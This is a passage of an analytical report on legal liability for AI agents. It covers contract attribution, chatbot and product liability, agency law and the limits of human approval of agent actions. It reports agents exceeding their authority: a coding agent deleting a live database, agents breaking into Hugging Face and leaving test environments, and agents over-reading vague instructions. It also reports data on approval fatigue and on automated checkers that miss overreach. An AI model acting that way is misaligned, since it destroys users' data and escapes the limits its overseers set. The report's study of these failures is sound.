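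Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), an electronic agent is only a program that acts without human review. A legal agent, by contrast, is a person, such as an employee or a broker, who agrees to act for someone else (the principal) and can make contracts that bind the principal. UETA's official comments treat software as the tool of whoever uses it. They assume that programs stay within preset instructions, but say that future programs might act autonomously and that courts may then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to account for this.

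The federal E-SIGN Act similarly provides that a contract is not invalid merely because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as the law attributes the software's action to the person the contract would bind. E-SIGN therefore leaves it to other law to identify that person.

UETA also protects people who make mistakes when dealing with a company's software. Someone who types 11 instead of 1 when ordering storage plans can cancel if the software gave her no chance to correct the error and she acts promptly. The rule doesn't apply if her own AI agent made the mistake.

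In July 2024, the United Nations commission on trade law adopted a newer model law on automated contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no legal force until a country enacts it. It expressly covers both software whose output can vary and software that always does the same thing. If the parties have agreed how to attribute an automated system's actions, that agreement applies. Otherwise, each action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

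That person need not have known about the individual steps, and can be hard to identify when several firms are involved. UNCITRAL's guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the storage plan, these factors point to the instructor or, more likely, to the firm she works for.

An unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution, so extra layers or wide discretion would not free the firm at this stage. But attribution only links an action to a person. UNCITRAL leaves the consequences to other law, including any claim against the company that supplied the software. The firm might have to pay for the storage plan and then recover the cost from the agent's developer.

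### An optional way out

The model law also includes an optional article on unexpected actions. Under this article, the other party cannot rely on an action the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

If the agent buys 20% more storage, the firm is bound by the purchase, because running out of space is an obvious reason to buy more. If the agent signs a ten-year contract for a thousand times the space a small office could use, the firm has a better case for getting out of it, but would still have to show that the seller should have noticed something was wrong. A seller that knows the size of its customer's business could notice easily, while one whose website sells to anyone might not.

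UNCITRAL made the article optional because some of those involved thought that existing contract law could deal with the problem and that a special rule might interfere with that law. Businesses can also settle the matter in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute had not yet approved as of May 2026.

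### Ether at 250 times the market price

The best-known dispute over a deal between two programs is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange used by B2C2, a trading firm. On 19 April 2017, B2C2's software sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate, the ether would have sold for about 12 bitcoin.

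The trouble began six days earlier, when Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders, which left few on the exchange.

B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had anticipated that there might sometimes be too few orders, so he had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, which kept the software running.

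Two other customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. With so few orders on the exchange, Quoine's software calculated that these customers might be unable to repay their loans. Without anyone contacting them first, the software automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best available price, which was now B2C2's fallback price.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because of a unilateral mistake. Under that doctrine, a party can escape a contract if it was mistaken about something fundamental and the other party knew of the mistake. But the parties had traded through programs, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

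Four of the five judges considered the programmer's state of mind. According to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), Quoine had to show that the programmer knew, or had reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and that he was acting to take advantage of that mistake.

The relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the contract was formed. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* notes that the trial court had considered only the time of writing. The longer period matters because a programmer may write innocent code, discover later that it is profiting from somebody's error, and leave it running.

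The majority found that Boonen had no such knowledge and had not foreseen the combination of events that produced the trades. Asia Law Network also cites an email he sent Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", asking for an urgent call, which suggests he was not quietly exploiting a fault. Quoine lost the contract claim but won its appeal on a separate claim for breach of trust.

Lord Mance, the only dissenter, would have let the mistaken side undo the trades. He argued that a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised at once that a price 250 times the market rate resulted from a serious error.

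As the dissent shows, the majority's rule has an awkward result. If Boonen had been at his screen and accepted the same price by hand, he could hardly have denied knowing that something was wrong, so B2C2 kept its claim to the profit partly because nobody was watching the trades. In the majority's favour, Quoine's own terms described completed orders as irreversible, and firms that trade automatically need to know that their trades will stand, though they also have to accept the ones that go against them.

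### Can the programmer rule work for AI agents?

The majority relied on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the programmer's knowledge was relevant because he had set the program's limits. Boonen had typed in the price of 10 bitcoin himself. In a comment on the trial ruling, the law firm Kingsley Napley suggests that the case would have been much harder if the computer had chosen its own price limits.

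An AI agent might do that. Suppose an instructor tells one to "buy ether when it's cheap". The company that trained the model has probably never heard of the exchange. The company that built the trading tool knows how the tool reaches the exchange, but not which offers it will accept. The instructor knows her goal, but may not see any offer until the agent has accepted it. A court looking for someone who knew about the other side's mistake may find nobody, in which case the contract stands. The majority's rule therefore makes a mistake harder to prove when an agent has wider discretion.

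The longer period solves part of the problem. An instructor who sees her agent profiting from an obvious fault, and lets it continue, knows enough for the rule to apply. The case is harder when the agent logs a price as an obvious error just before the purchase, but no human reads the log until later. A court could treat the log as the instructor's knowledge, but a rule about what the programmer knew gives it little basis to do so.

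Lord Mance's test suits AI agents better, because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have noticed about the deal, even if nobody actually noticed it. Its disadvantage is uncertainty. A price 250 times too high is an easy case, but one 30% too high could be a mistake or a bargain. UNCITRAL's drafters discussed a general rule for inferring a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but they left the matter to judges.

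### Air Canada's chatbot

A company may also be liable for what its software tells people. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts the Canadian case of *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022, Jake Moffatt needed a flight to his grandmother's funeral. The airline's chatbot told him he could pay full fare and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight.

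Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including fees. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

The award was for negligent misrepresentation, or carelessly giving false information, so Moffatt didn't need to prove that anyone at the airline had told the chatbot to offer the discount. The case is a modest precedent because the tribunal handles small claims, its decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. But it shows that calling software a "separate entity" does little to protect a company that has put the software in front of its own customers.

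### California bars one defence

California has since ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, "it shall not be a defense" that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI, so it could cover the instructor, her employer and the agent's developer.

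The law leaves other defences open. The following table applies them to the deleted accounts.

| Argument | Allowed? | What a defendant might say |
|---|---|---|
| The AI acted autonomously | No | "The agent chose to delete the accounts, so we are not responsible" |
| Causation | Yes | "The disk had already failed, so the accounts were gone before the agent ran" |
| Foreseeability | Yes | "Nobody could have expected a storage agent to do this" |
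| Comparative fault | Yes | "Your own staff told us they had a copy, and they didn't" |
| Any other recognised defence | Yes | "You sued too late" |

Comparative fault means someone else's carelessness contributed to the harm. The law allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". Legally, an AI system is neither, so a defendant can shift part of the blame to another firm but not to the system.

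An earlier version of the bill did not mention the defences it left open. The Senate committee reports that two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared it would stop defendants from presenting evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. The final law says defendants can still present evidence on all three.

That addition weakened the law in one important respect. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the earlier version, cites another committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI's autonomy made its actions unforeseeable. Under the final text, a defendant cannot plead that the agent acted by itself, but can present evidence that nobody could have foreseen what it did. In practice, lawyers may describe the same events as autonomous or as unforeseeable.

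Still, a defendant who claims that a mistake was unforeseeable needs evidence, which is getting harder to find for common mistakes. Most products have failed Qu and colleagues' clean-up test, so a developer or an office can hardly claim that the loss of a valuable file was unforeseeable.

The law also does not make anyone automatically liable. The client must still prove every element of her claim. For negligence, she must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to do so, and thereby caused the loss. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had ever succeeded by blaming an autonomous AI, so AB 316 rules out a possible defense more than it changes who wins. The Assembly committee also lists problems the law leaves unsolved. For example, an employer is generally not liable for what an employee does outside the scope of the job, and the owner of a rogue agent might argue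 that the agent also acted outside the scope of its work.

### The FTC chair's comparison with tools

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, made a broader argument at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. *A view from DC*, by Zweifel-Keegan, quotes him as saying that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. According to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026), Ferguson also said that companies had described systems as beyond human control when audit trails later showed that the systems had followed someone's instructions.

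These conference remarks are not a rule and do not bind a court, but they may indicate which cases the FTC will bring. Days later, news outlets reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a body that evaluates AI safety, over incidents that included agents leaving their test environments. Zweifel-Keegan goes further and predicts that companies will in effect need detailed logs of who authorised each task and with what limits. Ferguson said it was too early for new laws.

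The comparison works well when the tool does what someone told it to do, as with the fixed 90-day rule. It fits PocketOS's coding agent less well, because nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, applies Ferguson's remarks to that case and expects responsibility to fall on the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. Crane, his hosting company and the maker of his coding program could all fit those descriptions, so the comparison doesn't settle how they should share the loss.

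It also leaves open whether "someone" means the developer or the customer. Hennis notes that Reuters took Ferguson to mean developers who instruct agents, but thinks the reasoning applies equally to a company's own staff. The developer and customer are the same when a developer tests its own agent, as OpenAI did before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but they are usually different when a customer sets up a weekly task.

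Some laws also require intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that American hacking law is poorly suited to AI agents because it applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authority. If an agent breaks into a system that its instructor never thought about, the instructor may have been careless but did not intend the break-in. She might have to pay compensation without having committed a hacking offence.

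### European duties that depend on role

The European Union approaches this question mainly through each company's role. Its AI Act sets separate duties for the deployer and for the provider, a developer that supplies a system under its own name.

Under Article 26, as Hennis summarises it, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to competent people. A deployer also takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A company that used a general office agent to rank job applicants could therefore become a provider, since recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list.

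The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies with high-risk systems should therefore check the Act's latest consolidated text for the date. The change does not affect the weekly clean-up, because tidying an office disk is not a high-risk use.

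Authorities enforce the AI Act mainly through fines, and it does not give the client a right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to prove that somebody's fault caused their loss, but withdrew it in 2025. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new attempt. Until a new attempt succeeds, claims based on fault depend on each country's own law.

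### European liability for defective software

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

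The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A substantial modification after that date could bring an older agent under the new rules. Anyone other than the manufacturer who makes such a modification and then supplies the product or puts it into service becomes liable as its manufacturer.

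A directive works through national legislation, which EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass. A person generally can't rely on a directive itself in a claim against a private company, so victims in a country that misses the deadline would have to wait for the new national law or use the existing one.

The directive covers only injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the person does not use for work. The client's accounts are work data, so the directive does not cover their deletion, however defective the agent was. If the same agent deleted the instructor's holiday photographs from her home computer, she could have a claim. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could matter to users of programs such as OpenClaw.

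A defect may be hard to prove when the instruction is vague. A program set to delete files older than 90 days is plainly faulty if it deletes newer ones. An agent told to "keep storage tidy" that deletes an unopened folder may have made a poor choice but still meet the standard users can expect. The client or photographer would need to show that a reasonably safe agent would have asked first, spared the folder or kept a recoverable copy. Rival products that do so would help show this.

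### Should agency law apply?

Agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, has long dealt with agents who use their own discretion. If an employer tells an employee to tidy an archive and she carelessly shreds the only copy of a contract, the employer is generally liable even though nobody told her to shred it, because choosing what to shred was part of her job.

Some scholars want to apply these rules, or similar ones, to AI. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions. Because a program has no intentions for a court to examine, they argue for objective standards of conduct and for holding the people and companies that use or design the program responsible. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, has called on society to take the word "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense.

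Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents because they regard them as fundamentally software, which incentives and penalties cannot discipline as they do people. They would instead use agency law to identify harms, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and prevent those harms through engineering. For example, a company's API can refuse commands that an agent should not give. They also find a gap in current practice. A human agent owes her principal loyalty and must avoid conflicts of interest, and they argue that developers should train AI agents to meet similar standards.

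The ordinary law of agency supports them on one point. Agency requires consent from both sides, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not as an agent. There is also a practical difference between human and AI agents. If a human agent exceeds her authority, the person she dealt with can often sue her. But an AI agent has no money, so if its user could escape liability by showing that it had exceeded its authority, the victim might get nothing.

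The engineering proposal would make losses rarer, but it doesn't settle who bears them. A safer API could have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but Railway didn't have one, and someone had to bear the loss. For such cases, the most useful part of agency law is its rule that an employer is liable for the careless choices it leaves to others. A court could adopt that rule without pretending that a program consented to anything.

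Zittrain, Jordi Weinstock and Joshua Joseph have since compared AI systems to dogs. They classify the systems by how much risk each one poses and whether an identifiable person or organisation can answer for it (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | "Pomeranian": a city's advice chatbot | "Fox": an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
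| **High risk** | "Pit bull": software that prioritises emergency patients | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create more agents without oversight |

An agent's risk depends on what it can reach. PocketOS's coding agent had a routine job until it found a token that could delete a live database. The office's storage agent seems low-risk because it has an owner and does routine work, but the office could make it dangerous by saving a password where the agent can find it.

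The comparison suggests a workable rule about knowledge. At common law, the owner of an ordinary dog is traditionally strictly liable for a bite only if she knew the dog was dangerous. By analogy, an office might get some leniency the first time its software agent deleted something valuable, but none if it kept the same settings and the agent did it again.

### Applying the principles to the weekly clean-up

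The laws and proposals rest on different principles, which lead to different disputes when "keep storage tidy" destroys the client's accounts.

| Liability follows | Who would answer for the accounts | What the loose wording leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | The office, because its employee set the task | Whether deleting the accounts was part of what she asked for |
| The role | The office for access, testing and backups; the developer for the design and stated limits | Which of them should have prevented this deletion |
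| The product | The developer, if the agent was defective | How careful users can expect an agent to be |
| Agency law | The office, as if the agent were an employee | Whether the deletion was within the agent's job |

Under the fixed 90-day rule, almost all of this uncertainty disappears. The instructor ordered the deletion of every old file, and the software worked as described, without being defective or exceeding its authority. The office is therefore liable under all four principles. The principles diverge only when the software has discretion, and adding more reliable software to the chain would not change that.

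The instruction principle alone works poorly for the loose task. If it covers everything an agent does in response to a request, the instructor bears the risk of design faults she cannot see. If it covers only what she specifically asked for, she can avoid liability by being vague, much as participants in the die-roll experiments avoided asking outright for a lie. The role principle handles this better because it considers what each party could have done. Despite its title, Hennis's article illustrates this with a sales team that lets an agent merge duplicate customer records, and the agent merges two that were not duplicates. The developer answers for faulty merging software, and the team answers for giving the agent write access without a review step.

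The client's simplest claim is against the office, under whatever contract required it to look after her records. She doesn't need to know how the agent works to bring that claim. In California, the office could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. A claim against the developer would be harder because she probably has no contract with it, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's negligence. In the EU, she could not bring a product liability claim because the rules exclude data used for work.

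The office could then try to recover some of the money from the developer. Its chances would depend on their contract, which may cap the developer's liability at far less than the accounts were worth. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the remaining gaps in liability as especially serious for the companies that develop AI models. Here, for example, a developer could ship an agent that deletes too readily, and the offices that use it would pay for most of the losses.

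## Does human approval or supervision restore control?

An office that lets an agent merge customer records without review may have to pay for the agent's mistakes, as in Hennis's example of the sales team. How much control a review step restores depends on when the reviewer sees the agent's work and how closely she looks. She can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong, or check the results afterwards.

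| Part of control | Approving each action | Watching, with the power to interrupt | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | She can refuse or correct a step | She can redirect the agent partway | She can change the instruction for the next run |
| Foresee | She sees the next step, though perhaps not its effects | She sees little beyond what the agent announces | She learns what to expect next time |
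| Observe | She sees every step, if she reads the requests | She sees the work as it happens, while her attention lasts | She sees whatever the records contain |
| Stop or reverse | She can prevent the step | She can prevent only what the agent has not yet done | She can undo only what the system lets her recover |

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so Crane could hardly have interrupted it even if he had been watching. He could have saved the database if he had been asked to approve the deletion and had read the request. A review the next morning could also have saved it if Railway's API had already delayed deletions by 48 hours.

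A supervisor who interrupts also has to know what will stop the harm. Knight Capital's engineers intervened during the faulty trading and made it worse by removing the wrong code.

The weekly clean-up runs at 11 pm on Sunday, when nobody is at the office computer. Instead of deleting files then, the agent could list the ones it proposes to delete and wait for approval on Monday morning. The instructor would regain her chance to refuse, and a few hours' delay hardly matters for old files.

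### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has some of the most detailed figures on how people supervise AI agents. It drew on whole sessions in Claude Code and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models.

| Measure | New users or the simplest tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
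|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let every action through automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. The first two rows come from Claude Code, and the third comes from the customers' agents.

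Anthropic interprets the first two rows as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users thus move towards the observer's role, one of the five user roles, though they can still do more than switch the agent off.

The rise in interruptions is good evidence that some experienced users still watch, because a person who has stopped watching can't interrupt. But the figures are averages, and they would look the same if half of the experienced users had stopped paying attention and the other half interrupted more. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And since Claude Code asked for approval by default, some of the increase in automatic approval may only reflect people learning how to change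 the setting.

Users also interrupt Claude for reasons other than preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The third row gives weaker evidence. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified the tool calls. It sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. The researchers could also see only single tool calls, so they would have missed a person who reviewed the finished work. All the data come from one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results more easily than in law or medicine.

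The agent's own questions are another form of supervision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to seek approval. These stops return to the instructor a choice she may not have known she had. But the experiments on clarifying questions found that models differ greatly in what missing information they detect, and Anthropic accepts that Claude may stop at the wrong moments.

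The study therefore supports the view that some users changed how they supervised, but it cannot rule out that others stopped supervising. It also does not show how much protection the approvals had given.

### Do people notice a dangerous request?

People who face a long series of approval requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Researchers who want to measure attention need to include requests that a careful person would refuse.

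Anthropic had a research company run such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Anthropic then compared their answers with those of auto mode, where a separate AI check, rather than a person, reviews the agent's actions.

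| | Automatic check blocked the command | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check caught 89%. Having a human review commands after the check would have helped very little, since the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed.

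In the earlier five-layer model, a check that caught 80% of the errors raised the chain's success rate from 77% to 95%, but one that caught 13.6% would raise it only to 80%.

Fatigue explains only part of the failure. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so even fresh testers approved about five out of six. They may have trusted the program, failed to understand the command, or cared little about a computer that wasn't theirs. The last possibility is the experiment's main weakness, because people might look harder if their own data were at stake. Another weakness is that Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead.

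Trust in the program would be an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in a simulated flight task in 1999. Every participant had reliable instruments, and some also had a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Participants with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97% for those without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when the instruments contradicted it. In a follow-up the next year, participants made fewer such errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability can therefore improve supervision as well as settle who answers for a failure.

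People seem more willing to challenge an agent when they can judge what it proposes. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Some of those users had probably just changed their minds about what they wanted, so the figures don't show that people are good at finding dangers in a plan. Still, someone who tells an agent to "keep storage tidy" knows which folders hold client work, even if she can't read the command that would delete them. Asking her to approve the choices her instruction left open would do more good than asking her to approve every command.

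### Letting software approve the actions

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting in a mode that skips approvals. When auto mode's automatic check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking a person for approval.

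The check adds another layer of discretion, because it has to determine what the user authorised. In an example from Anthropic much like the clean-up task, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The check would block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

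An earlier version of the checker let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A vague instruction therefore causes much the same error in the checker as in the agent. The checker's mistakes are easier to contain, though, because it can only allow or block an action, and blocking a harmless one usually leads to one more attempt.

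Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is harder to interpret than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

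Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment suggests that this review needs to happen separately, with time to think, because people would probably approve one more request in a long series without considering it.

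### The moral crumple zone

A person who clicks "approve" on a command she doesn't understand has little control over it, yet her click may make her look responsible. Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*, comparing it to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, the nearest human in a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame and so protect the technology. This can happen without anyone planning it.

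An Observer column, republished as Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, applies the idea to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France flight. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open while a control panel light suggested it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve. The operators misread the situation partly because their instruments didn't show it directly.

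A moral crumple zone exists only if the person had little control and received more blame than that control justified. If she could easily have prevented the harm, blaming her may be fair even when the company behind the system also deserves blame.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 tests both conditions. Uber was trying out a modified, self-driving Volvo with an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. It is a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents without assigning legal fault.

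| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Approached at 45 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg, but never classified her as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Came out of a curve, where an attentive driver would have had Herzberg in view | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determined that a crash was imminent, then held back braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
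| 0.2 | Did not brake hard, because braking could no longer prevent the crash | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Began to steer away |

The car's software classified Herzberg alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and so could not predict her path. Uber had added the one-second pause to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over.

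Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time. Vasquez was streaming a video throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of the drive looking down.

Uber had weakened almost every other safeguard. To avoid possible radar interference, it had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or reduced its force. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely checked the video recordings of operators. According to the NTSB, people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable.

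The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Green objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*, arguing that Vasquez's attention was bound to lapse after 72 uneventful runs of the route. He finds it inexplicable that the NTSB accepted this problem and still put her first. His argument is a strong reason to blame Uber, which could have predicted the lapse. It excuses Vasquez less, because choosing to stream a video is easier to avoid than letting one's mind wander.

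Vasquez bore much more of the blame in court. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The criminal outcome fits Elish's idea better than the crash does, because Vasquez had some control but was the only party prosecuted.

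When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that alerted operators and their supervisors when an operator looked away for several seconds. Uber could have taken all of these measures before the crash, with some engineering work where needed.

### Benavides v Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road at all times. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit. He was doing 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

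McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking and that driving safely was his responsibility. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), both sides accepted that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

But both sides also accepted facts that counted against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the parked vehicle and a pedestrian, yet it gave no audible warning and didn't use its emergency brakes. The manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and similar roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on small county roads like this one. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car in park, and setting off again with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded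 all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, an argument that had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). This time the victims were bystanders. Judge Beth Bloom held that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

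In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, the law firm Hanson Bridgett reports. Tesla still owed $243 million. About $43 million was its share of the victims' compensation, and the other $200 million was punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

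The appeal could still change the result. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, lists it as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which includes a July brief urging the court to throw out the verdict. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to do the same, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

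McGee was not a moral crumple zone in the full sense, because he could have prevented the crash by looking up and Tesla still bore part of the blame. The 67–33 split separates his failure to supervise from Tesla's failure to act on his record, which seems right. Uber also had recordings that could have shown how its operators behaved. A company that relies on people to supervise its machine should check whether they do, especially when it already collects the evidence.

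The same reasoning applies to developers of AI agents. If a developer knows that its users approve 97% of requests and that testers missed most of the dangerous ones, it can't fairly treat a click as proof that the user understood and accepted the risk.

### Britain's law on automated vehicles

Uber and Tesla both relied on a person to watch a machine that did most of the driving. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* avoids this arrangement for cars the government authorises as self-driving. While such a car drives itself, a person in a position to take over is the "user-in-charge". The law still treats her as the driver, but the Act generally gives her immunity from offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. Once she takes control, she is responsible for her driving in the usual way.

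| Situation | Who answers for the way the car drives |
|---|---|
| The person is driving, with or without driver assistance | The driver |
| An authorised car is driving itself with a user-in-charge | The authorised self-driving entity |
| The car has asked her to take over and the transition period has ended | Usually the user-in-charge |
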